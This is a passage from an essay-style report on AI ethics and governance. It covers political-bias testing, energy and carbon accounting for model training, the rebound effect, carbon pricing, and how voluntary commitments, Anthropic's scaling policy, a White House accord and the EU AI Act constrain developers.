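Both companies worked mainly with American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models treat pairs of countries in international conflicts. In 22.3 per cent of pairs, one Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise of a question for one country but not the other. A test comparing Democrats with Republicans would not detect this. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models a well-known political quiz in 300 versions. Most models leaned to the libertarian left on average, but the results changed considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

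Other researchers compare models with an outside standard. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, use the votes of real parties, while Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a tool that uses opinion polls. Voters and their representatives often disagree, so a model could look central by one standard and extreme by the other, and neither standard shows which answers are true.

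Perfect neutrality may be impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Developers can design a chatbot to give two sides equal space and favour neither, but readers may still come away preferring one. Rawls thought neutral effects were unachievable. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) similarly argues that developers can only approximate neutrality and that the best way to do so depends on the context.

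### Who should set the target?

Developers now set most targets. They know their models best, and they can change a test within weeks if it measures the wrong thing. But they have an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic can answer that it released its prompts and grading instructions, so rivals and critics can rerun the test. This is a good answer to a suspicion of cheating, but a weaker one to critics who think the target itself is wrong, because they can publish a better test but can't make the company use it.

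Users could instead decide what counts as fair. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Anthropic already lets customers who build products on Claude configure it with their own values.

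However, the user is often not the person at risk. An official uses the fraud model, and an honest claimant has no say in its settings. Users may also see a slant in a true answer. Even so, users can have a choice where they bear most of the consequences. Someone who wants a chatbot to argue like a socialist or a libertarian can reasonably have one, as long as it gets the facts right and those preferences don't affect its decisions about other people.

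The law can protect people who never chose the model, and it binds every company at once. But a new government can reverse the target, as Trump did with Biden's. A developer who spent 2024 correcting for historical inequality could find in 2025 that the government saw that correction as the problem. Defenders of legal targets can reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's policy team. The GSA also revised its clause after two rounds of public comment, although most of the pressure described in the press came from companies. The reversal is a better argument against setting targets by presidential order than against setting them by legislation, which is usually harder to undo.

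Public participation would give the people affected a say. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers learn from the communities whose language their systems process, and that they question who holds power over the technology. They cite an experiment in which people rating tweets for offensiveness were much less likely to mark African American English as offensive after researchers told them about the dialect. Speakers of the dialect could have pointed out the problem before anyone trained a filter on the ratings. For the fraud model, officials could show claimants from both groups the table of errors and ask which errors do the most damage. Claimants know things that engineers may not, such as how long a family can manage without a payment.

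The people who attend a consultation may not represent everyone else. Organisers can solve much of this problem by choosing participants by lot and paying them for their time. A majority may also accept errors that fall on a minority. Protecting the minority requires a legal limit that no majority can vote away, such as a maximum share of honest claims that a model may flag in any group. Within that limit, claimants could help choose which errors to reduce first, and engineers could work out how to reduce them.

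## Counting and cutting the energy and carbon cost

People who disagree about what makes a model fair can still agree on how much electricity it used, because a meter can measure it. Nobody disputes that using less is better, so energy use looks like the harm best suited to engineering. People still disagree about which electricity to count, and about whether making models more efficient is enough if total electricity use keeps rising.

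### From kilowatt-hours to tonnes

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gave two formulas for calculating the energy use and carbon emissions of a training run. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and one, Jeff Dean, had complained that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored gains in efficiency.

kWh = hours × processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1000

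tonnes of CO2e = kWh × kg of CO2e per kWh ÷ 1000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads add 50 per cent to the computers' energy use.

Their main example is the Transformer, a design from 2017 that language models still use. Training one early version took 84 hours on eight ordinary graphics chips, each drawing 296 watts with its supporting equipment. In a data centre with the average American PUE of 1.59, that comes to

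84 × 8 × 296 × 1.59 ÷ 1000 = 316 kWh

The average American grid emitted 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh, so the run would have emitted about 136 kg. Patterson and colleagues compared this with training the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient design of equal accuracy, on Google's own chips in Iowa. That run used 30 kWh and, by their count, emitted 2.4 kg, 57 times less. The table separates the four causes of the difference. All rows but the last assume the average American grid.

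| Change | Energy (kWh) | Emissions (kg CO2e) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 316 | 136 | |
| Google's data centre | 221 | 95 | 1.4 times |
| A more efficient model | 185 | 79 | 1.2 times |
| Google's chips | 30 | 13 | 6.2 times |
| Google's power supply | 30 | 2.4 | 5.4 times |

The size of the improvement from the power supply depends on how emissions are counted. The Iowa grid was slightly dirtier than the American average, at 0.478 kg per kWh. Google reached its figure of 0.080 by subtracting the clean power it had bought on the same grid for the same hours. Without that subtraction, the run's emissions come to 14.3 kg, and the total improvement is 9.5-fold instead of 57-fold. The subtraction is reasonable if Google's contracts led to wind farms that would not otherwise exist, but this can't be confirmed by metering.

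The two formulas leave out the manufacture of the chips, which made up much of the French model Lucie's footprint, and everything that happens after training. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker NVIDIA that running models accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the computing work. Bray was shocked to find similar figures for energy. He had hoped that companies could share the cost of training a few public models, but concluded that this would deal with at most a fifth of the problem.

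A developer who minimises only training energy may choose a model that uses more energy overall. Suppose a model uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use. If doubling the training energy cuts the energy used per answer by 20 per cent, the total falls from 100 units to 92.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to energy use, as Goldberg argued. Patterson and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while training Google's Switch Transformer, which had more than eight times as many parameters, took only 179 MWh.

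### The 284-tonne estimate

The 284 tonnes that Bender and colleagues cited from Strubell's team were for the automated search that discovered the Evolved Transformer. Google ran that search, and Patterson and colleagues put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

Most of the difference arose because Strubell's team assumed that every test was full-sized. Google's researchers had compared candidate designs on a small version of the task and scaled up only the best, so the team's estimate of the computing was 18.7 times too high. Correcting this alone reduces the carbon estimate from 284 tonnes to about 15. The team had also assumed ordinary chips in an average American data centre, and Google's better equipment explains the remaining factor of about five.

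Some later papers and press reports made the error larger by treating the emissions figure for the search as the figure for training one model. A search happens once, and anyone can reuse the result. Training the Evolved Transformer emitted 2.4 kg, so these reports overstated the emissions by a factor of about 120,000. Using the new design to train a single Google chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, more than the search emitted.

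On Twitter, Strubell agreed that Google's figure was more accurate, but said this was mainly because Google could use private data, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. Strubell called the original estimate completely reasonable given what was known in 2019. That is a good defence of the smaller error, but the larger one concerned the small test task, which Google's researchers had described publicly, although Patterson and colleagues admit that the details were scattered and hard to piece together.

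Strubell objected more strongly to how the argument had continued. In the thread, Strubell accused Dean and Patterson, both far more senior, of using their power to protect their own or Google's reputation. Strubell added that Dean's repeated criticism drew attention to an "old, irrelevant estimate" while companies put much bigger models into everyday use. The Google paper supports this last point. Its figure for training GPT-3 is nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes, so a real model had already exceeded the wrong number that Bender and colleagues relied on.

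### When duty and business diverge

Patterson and colleagues write that reducing emissions is "not only a moral obligation but ultimately sound business". This is the moderate engineering position, which accepts a duty and expects good engineering to fulfil it. They are right that duty and business interest agree for most of the steps in the table. A more efficient model saves researchers' time. Across four generations of Google's chips, power use rose and fell almost exactly with the total cost of owning the machines, so a company that wants cheaper computing will usually use less energy per calculation.

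Clean power is less certain to be good business. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that American data centre developers facing long waits for a grid connection plan to burn gas at their own sites. It expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A company competing with rivals may lose more money by opening a year late than it would save by waiting for wind power.

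Companies also have a business reason to use less energy for each answer, but not to sell fewer answers. In a footnote, Patterson and colleagues concede that cheaper training may lead more people to train models and so increase energy use, but they consider this a better risk than continuing to use inefficient models. That is a sensible way to choose between efficient and inefficient models, but people harmed by emissions are affected by the total. If developers owe those people a reduction, they still owe it when it means losing sales.

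### Has the footprint of training levelled off?

A year later the same group forecast, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean power. By 2021 these practices had cut emissions in the Transformer example 747-fold, and a new Google language model, GLaM, had beaten GPT-3 on quality with about a fourteenth of the training emissions.

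The paper also disclosed that machine learning used between 10 and 15 per cent of Google's energy in a sample week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, according to the two papers. If machine learning's share stayed the same, its energy use rose by about a quarter.

Past experience gave the forecast some support. Between 2010 and 2018, the computing capacity of the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent, while their electricity use grew by only 6 per cent. Forecasters in 2010 had expected electricity use to grow by 70 per cent.

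Efficiency has since improved even faster. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) recounts Google's report that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in one year. But a median doesn't reflect how much energy the largest tasks use. If 99 prompts use 0.1 watt-hours each and one long task uses 100, the median is 0.1 watt-hours but the average is 1.1. Long tasks are becoming common, and the IEA estimates that making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

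Total electricity use has risen anyway. Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent. In spring 2026, the agency estimated that all data centres together had used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it expected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

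Companies' own reports show the same pattern. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, cite reports published by 2024 in which Google's emissions had risen 48 per cent since 2019, mainly because of its data centres, and Microsoft's had risen 29 per cent since 2020. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, add that Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024, even though Google was getting over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier.

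These figures do not strictly refute the forecast, because it covered only training and they do not separate training from use. The forecast also depended on everyone adopting the four practices, and the decade is not over. But the formula for energy gives little reason to expect that the energy use of the largest training runs has levelled off. GPT-3 trained on about 10,000 chips, and Elon Musk's company xAI says its Colossus data centre has 200,000. Running all of them for 30 days at 1,000 watts each, with a PUE of 1.1, would take about 158,000 MWh, more than 120 times as much as training GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues correctly predicted that efficiency would improve enormously, but they wrongly expected it to keep up with demand.

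Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* why efficiency gains may not offset growing demand as they did in the 2010s. Demand for video or social media slows when people run out of time to watch. Reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, keep improving with more computing, so a company can use every saving for longer reasoning. Some of the easy savings have also been made already. The best data centres have a PUE of about 1.1, and removing all the remaining overhead would save only 9 per cent of their energy.

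Wiesner and colleagues overstate the demand when they call it virtually unbounded, since somebody has to pay for it. The IEA also reports shortages of memory chips and grid connections, and says further building will depend on investors' confidence. These limits may slow the growth, but they result from scarcity and cost rather than efficiency.

### The rebound effect

When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people may use more of it. This growth in use, which cancels part or all of the saving, is the rebound effect. Economists measure it as

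rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and uses 1 watt-hour for each, or 1,000 kWh in total. Engineers cut the energy per answer to 0.1 watt-hours and expect to save 900 kWh a day. But the lower cost then leads people to ask more questions.

| Questions a day after the improvement | Energy used (kWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0% |
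| 3 million | 300 | 22% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100% |
| 15 million | 1,500 | 156% |

The last row is an example of Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

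Growth in use counts as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. If the chatbot would have reached 15 million questions anyway because it had become more useful, it would have used 15,000 kWh a day without the improvement, so the engineers would have saved 13,500 kWh a day with no rebound. Rising totals are therefore weak evidence of rebound. Luccioni and colleagues give as an example NVIDIA's shipping over a million more AI chips in 2024 than in 2023, but some of that growth came from people wanting better models rather than cheaper ones.

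Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence for rebound is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls it one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds that research on such wider effects is limited and mostly conceptual. The second description fits AI better. Economists have observed rebound in water use, road travel and farming, but nobody seems to have measured how much of AI's growth comes from falling energy costs. This uncertainty matters for choosing a remedy, because if rebound is large, government funding for more efficient chips will reduce emissions less than hoped.

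Luccioni and colleagues also describe indirect effects. Apple's AI features, for example, ran only on its newest iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked. Some indirect effects help the environment. In one study, Google's route planning cut the emissions of journeys by an average of 3.4 per cent, though people may use the time they save to travel more. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is several times what data centres are likely to use in 2030, but much of this potential saving would come from controlling factories and power grids, which doesn't necessarily require a chatbot.

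In *Jevons' Paradox*, Masley objects to treating extra use as bad in itself. If cars become so efficient that everyone can afford one, emissions may rise, but many people who could not travel before will be able to. This is a fair point about the people who drive, but it does not help those who are harmed by the emissions and still have no car, so it leaves open what the drivers owe them.

### Power, water and air near a data centre

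A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but smoke, water shortages and strain on the power supply mainly affect people nearby, who may benefit no more from a model than anyone else.

xAI says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Wiesner and colleagues cite press reports from 2025 that methane gas turbines supplied most of the site's power, that many of them were thought to lack full permits, and that they caused substantial local air pollution and protests. The residents need cleaner power or fewer turbines. A more efficient model would not necessarily help them, because xAI could use the spare power to train another one. Running a turbine without a permit is a failure of obligation, since getting a permit before burning gas is not a technical challenge.

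Cooling can also strain local water supplies. Microsoft's water consumption rose by 34 per cent between 2021 and 2022, to 1.7 billion gallons, and Google's rose by about 20 per cent. These company-wide totals are a poor measure of the harm, because a gallon taken during a drought matters far more than one taken from a large river. Cutting carbon emissions can also increase the harm to local water, for example if a company moves its computers to a sunny, dry region to use solar power.

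Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. According to the IEA, a large new customer can raise prices for everyone by forcing expensive investment if the grid has little spare capacity, but a steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs if there is plenty. Loudoun County in Virginia has 25 million square feet of data centres, which put extreme strain on the local electricity supply, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Ireland and the Netherlands have halted new data centres in some regions. Regulators can also require data centres, rather than households, to pay for the new power lines that data centres need.

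### One model's share is small

Patterson and colleagues argue that training any one model adds very little to energy use and emissions. Training GPT-3 emitted about as much carbon as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Training the four large Google models they studied used less than 0.005 per cent of the company's energy for a year. One of these, a translation model, could serve two billion people, which would make its training emissions per person lower than those of a single text message.

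The whole industry's share is also modest. The IEA expects data centres to use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. It projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes of growth in electricity demand in 2025. The share is larger in some countries. Bray quotes an estimate from February 2025 that data centres used four or five per cent of American electricity, and calls this huge.

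As with other harms that many people cause together, causing only a small share does not remove an obligation. It can reduce the obligation, because a fair share of the work of fixing a small problem is also small.

The argument is most convincing for individual users. According to the IEA, a simple text question typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If AI answered all the world's ordinary internet searches this way, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Someone worried about their own emissions would do better to think about flights and heating.

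This argument is less convincing for a company, which makes choices for all its users at once. Cutting 0.1 watt-hours from each of a billion answers a day would save 36,500 MWh a year, about 28 times the energy used to train GPT-3. Gujral and colleagues point out that companies also choose to run models when no one has asked, for example by making AI answers the default in a search engine. Users cannot be responsible for the energy a company uses on answers they did not want.

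### Paying for reductions elsewhere

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all pledged to reach net-zero emissions, mostly by buying renewable energy and carbon offsets. A company that buys an offset pays someone else to avoid or remove as much carbon as it emits. If the reduction is real, the climate is no worse off, so an offset can satisfy an obligation not to add to global warming.

It is hard to prove that the reduction is real. It must be *additional*, meaning that it would not have happened without the payment. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and pays a landowner to preserve a forest that stores the same amount. If the landowner never meant to cut it down, the company has still added 100 tonnes to the air. Patterson and colleagues warn that buying such credits instead of reducing one's own emissions makes climate change worse.

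Buying renewable power raises similar problems. Under the usual rules, a company can match electricity it uses in Georgia in July with clean electricity generated in Montana in November, which does not replace the coal or gas that a Georgia power station burned in July. Google has matched all its yearly electricity use this way since 2017, and on that basis Patterson and colleagues described the remaining carbon from training at Google as "zero even today". Yet Google reports that its emissions have risen since 2019. It aims to meet a stricter standard by 2030, which requires clean power from the same grid in the same hour it is used. Long-term contracts also do more good than certificates alone, because they guarantee the income a developer needs to finance a new wind farm.

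Pledges can also leave out emissions that a company helps to cause. Some Microsoft employees estimated that one deal to help Exxon Mobil extract more oil with AI could add over six times as much carbon as Microsoft planned to remove that year. Microsoft did not include that carbon in its own accounts. Gujral and colleagues say, without judging anyone's motives, that sustainability claims begin to work as greenwashing when companies point to efficiency while their total burdens rise. The criticism is fair where a company uses energy per prompt to suggest that its total impact is under control. But Gujral and colleagues overstate their case when they write that research "thoroughly debunks" the idea of cutting emissions while computing grows. If clean power replaced fossil fuels quickly enough, emissions could fall even as electricity use rose.

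Carbon offsets do not reduce the air pollution that gas turbines cause nearby. A company that offsets all its carbon by funding a forest in another country may still owe residents near its turbines in Memphis cleaner power or compensation.

### Putting a price on carbon

A government can instead impose a Pigouvian tax, which charges for emissions at a rate that reflects the damage they do. Wiesner and colleagues favour either this tax or a cap to limit rebound. Under the tax, people can use AI as they like if they are willing to pay for the damage. Companies can also charge their own departments for carbon, as the computer architects' group SIGARCH recommends, but a company that sets its own price can lower it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

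A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would have added about $55,000 to the cost of training GPT-3, which emitted 552 tonnes. That would hardly have stopped OpenAI. If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, the tax would come to $35 billion that year, but five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. The tax would therefore do more to change where companies get their power than to stop them building. It would add about 4 cents to a kilowatt-hour from the American grid, at its average 2020 emissions, and nothing to one from a wind farm.

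Supporters of the tax can reply that it has still worked, because companies that keep emitting after paying for the damage must expect benefits worth more than the damage. This addresses the complaint that emissions are wasteful, but only partly the complaint that they are unfair, because the money goes to the government that collects the tax. A family in Sudan receives none of it unless that government passes some on. Local air pollution would also need a separate charge, since it can be severe even where carbon emissions are modest.

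The usual objection to rules aimed at AI is that a kilowatt-hour does the same harm whatever people use it for. Luccioni and colleagues quote Daniel Castro, who compares AI's energy use with that of "watching television, microwaving popcorn" and lighting. They reply that AI is already causing harm and could transform the whole economy, and that society can judge some uses more necessary than others. These are good reasons to watch AI closely, but they do not show that a tonne of carbon from a chatbot should cost more than a tonne from a television. A carbon tax has the advantage of charging the same for both.

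### Limiting use

A cap limits the total, and efficiency determines how much people can do within it. If regulators allow a data centre 1,000 kWh a day, the chatbot in the earlier example can answer ten million questions after the improvement but not fifteen million. Rebound can use up the saving but cannot raise the total above the cap. A tax does not guarantee a limit, because nobody knows beforehand how companies will respond to a given price.

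Gujral and colleagues want to require developers to show that a new data centre reduces total harm before they can expand. Governments could also tie approval to new renewable power and limits on electricity use. This would protect neighbours well, because regulators can set the limits to suit local water and air. But few new factories or hospitals could show that they reduce total harm, since almost any new building uses some energy and materials. A requirement to bring enough clean power and stay within local limits is easier to defend. One reader of Bray's essay suggested a similar rule, a licence that requires data centres to run on renewables.

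Wiesner and colleagues also consider restricting energy-hungry reasoning models to valuable uses, such as cancer research, and keeping them out of holiday planning, advertising and entertainment. Someone would have to decide whose purposes justify the electricity. A person with a disability may depend on a model to plan a trip that others find easy to plan. Restricting purposes is also an inefficient way to save energy, because a text answer about hotels uses very little, while an agent doing worthwhile research may use thousands of times more. A limit on total emissions would save more without anyone having to judge the purpose of each question.

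A limit in one country may also send the work to another with dirtier power, and companies have little reason to accept limits that their rivals can ignore. In 2025, 37 AI companies joined several countries in a Coalition for Sustainable AI. Its members agreed to develop standards for measuring energy use and to share research on efficiency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*. The article argues that such voluntary commitments are unlikely to contain the rebound effect.

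## How commitments are made binding

A company that joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and then did nothing would risk little more than embarrassment. The same is true of many other promises about safeguards, including technology companies' pledges to reach net-zero emissions. How much a promise constrains a developer depends on who checks that it is kept, what happens if it is broken, and how easily the developer can get around it.

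| Means | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company principles | The company itself | Bad publicity, loss of staff | Vague wording, or a new version |
| Professional code | A professional body | At worst, expulsion | Never joining |
| Voluntary agreement | Auditors, other signatories, the press | Bad publicity | A lenient auditor, or withdrawal |
| Law | A regulator | Fines, or exclusion from the market | Thin paperwork, or selling elsewhere |
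| Liability | A court, if someone sues | Damages | Blaming another company in the chain |

A government can make a voluntary agreement binding by turning it into law. It can also write a standard into its own purchasing contracts, as with the American order against "woke AI".

### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of their lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. An expert group advising the European Commission, for instance, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this resemblance was falsely reassuring because principles work in medicine only with the support of institutions that AI development lacks.

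Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A private AI company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Its developers, customers and the people its product affects may want different things, so their interests compete in each ethical decision.

Doctors also have a long record of what counts as bad practice, much of it written after disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and medical boards have had decades to turn broad principles into rules for particular cases. AI developers have to interpret words such as "fairness" for themselves, and Mittelstadt thinks agreement on the word hides disagreement about what it requires. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, both sides could say they wanted fair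 predictions.

Finally, medicine has courts and licensing boards to punish negligence. The two largest professional bodies for software engineers, the ACM and the IEEE, publish codes of ethics. But they can do no more than expel a member who breaks the code, and an expelled engineer can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on many professions found that codes had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

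The gaps may also not be permanent, since doctors once lacked these institutions too. Mittelstadt proposes starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Some gaps have narrowed since 2019 without licences, as more companies now employ specialists in responsible AI and the European Union has a law with large fines. But the aims still differ. The developer of a hiring assistant works for the employer who buys it, and nobody involved has a professional duty to put the applicant first.

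### Are ethics statements public relations?

Critics have called many company principles virtue signalling, meant to delay regulation and keep discussion on abstract problems and technical solutions. Mittelstadt finds the charge hard to dismiss. A company gives up nothing by signing a vague code, and doing so improves its reputation at once and gives politicians a reason not to legislate.

*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared AI companies' websites with their technical documents and their chatbots' answers. Google and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI discussed responsible AI on their websites, but their technical documents used its vocabulary only occasionally. The study concluded that companies pay more attention to legal responsibilities than to voluntary ones. Counting words is a rough measure, because a company can report a careful bias test without using the phrase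 "responsible AI". Still, a company that took its principles seriously would probably mention them to its engineers as well as to the public.

The usual defense of a public promise is that it gives people something to hold the company to. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against them before release. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, for example, an auditor can ask to see the results of a hiring test. This defense depends on the company's willingness to keep the promise once it becomes expensive.

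### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the reply because its original promise was unusually specific. It covered catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, but not bias or energy use. In September 2023 the company set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause the model's development and release.

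According to Anthropic (2026), its voluntary policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such frameworks by law. In this case, a voluntary promise seems to have helped bring about regulation rather than delay it.

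On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. One of its reasons was that it could not reliably tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models arrive before such trials end. A promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" depends on measuring X reliably, which Anthropic could not do in this case.

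Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also gave competition as a reason, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". But the pause was meant for exactly that situation, because a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready matters most when they turn out to be very hard to build.

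Anthropic offered more openness in place of the pause. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outsiders review its reports only under narrow conditions. For example, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an automated system to attack its own safeguards, and decided for itself when it had met that goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so nearly three months early, which may well be right.

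Anthropic lost some trust by breaking the promise. A footnote in the old policy had allowed it to relax its own safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without similar safeguards, but many people had believed the commitment was unconditional, and the company had not corrected them. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy. After some hesitation, they decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi also credited the company for breaking its commitments openly, but said it was giving up on hard limits altogether.

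Nine months later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can show restraint without having promised it. But outsiders could not have predicted this pause from the policy, and they cannot object under the policy if Anthropic ends it early. Amodei does not seem to think voluntary restraint is enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) pairs the company's own steps with proposed principles for legislation.

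The reply about holding companies to their promises is therefore partly right. Because Anthropic had written down what it would do, critics could see exactly what it took back. A company that had promised only to be "responsible" could have made the same change unnoticed. But critics could only complain. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July (Anthropic, 2026), which shows how easily a company can rewrite a rule that it alone controls.

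### The White House Accord

If companies break promises because their rivals have not made the same ones, one remedy is for the rivals to promise together. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

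The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for the internal controls and reviews by the boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies are due to hire their auditors before the standards are ready, and without standards an auditor can describe what a company does but has little basis for saying that it falls short.

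A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. It also chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. These weaknesses matter more for the quality of the audits than for the deadlines. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. It is harder to check whether the auditor asked difficult questions.

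The accord gives some support to the charge that voluntary promises hold off regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the unveiling, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. If it did, the accord could serve as a first draft for a law, much as Anthropic's policy did for the frameworks that some governments now require.

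### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based and whether or not it agrees. AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act GPAI Enforcement Live 2 Aug 2026* lists the main duties. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

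Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The summary resembles part of a datasheet, which companies publish voluntarily. Because the rule covers every such company, an honest one is no longer at a special disadvantage for being open. The summary does not list every page, so a blogger may learn that a developer used a large archive of blogs but not whether the archive included hers.

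The rule on energy is weaker. Annex XI, as passed in 2024, requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. The company must give this information to regulators on request but does not have to publish it. The rule sets no limit on consumption, so a developer can comply however much energy it reports using. Regulators could use the figures to set a limit later, but the reporting does not directly benefit people who live near a data centre.

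These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can now request documents and access models to evaluate them. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the company hires the evaluator.

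The largest possible fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × T

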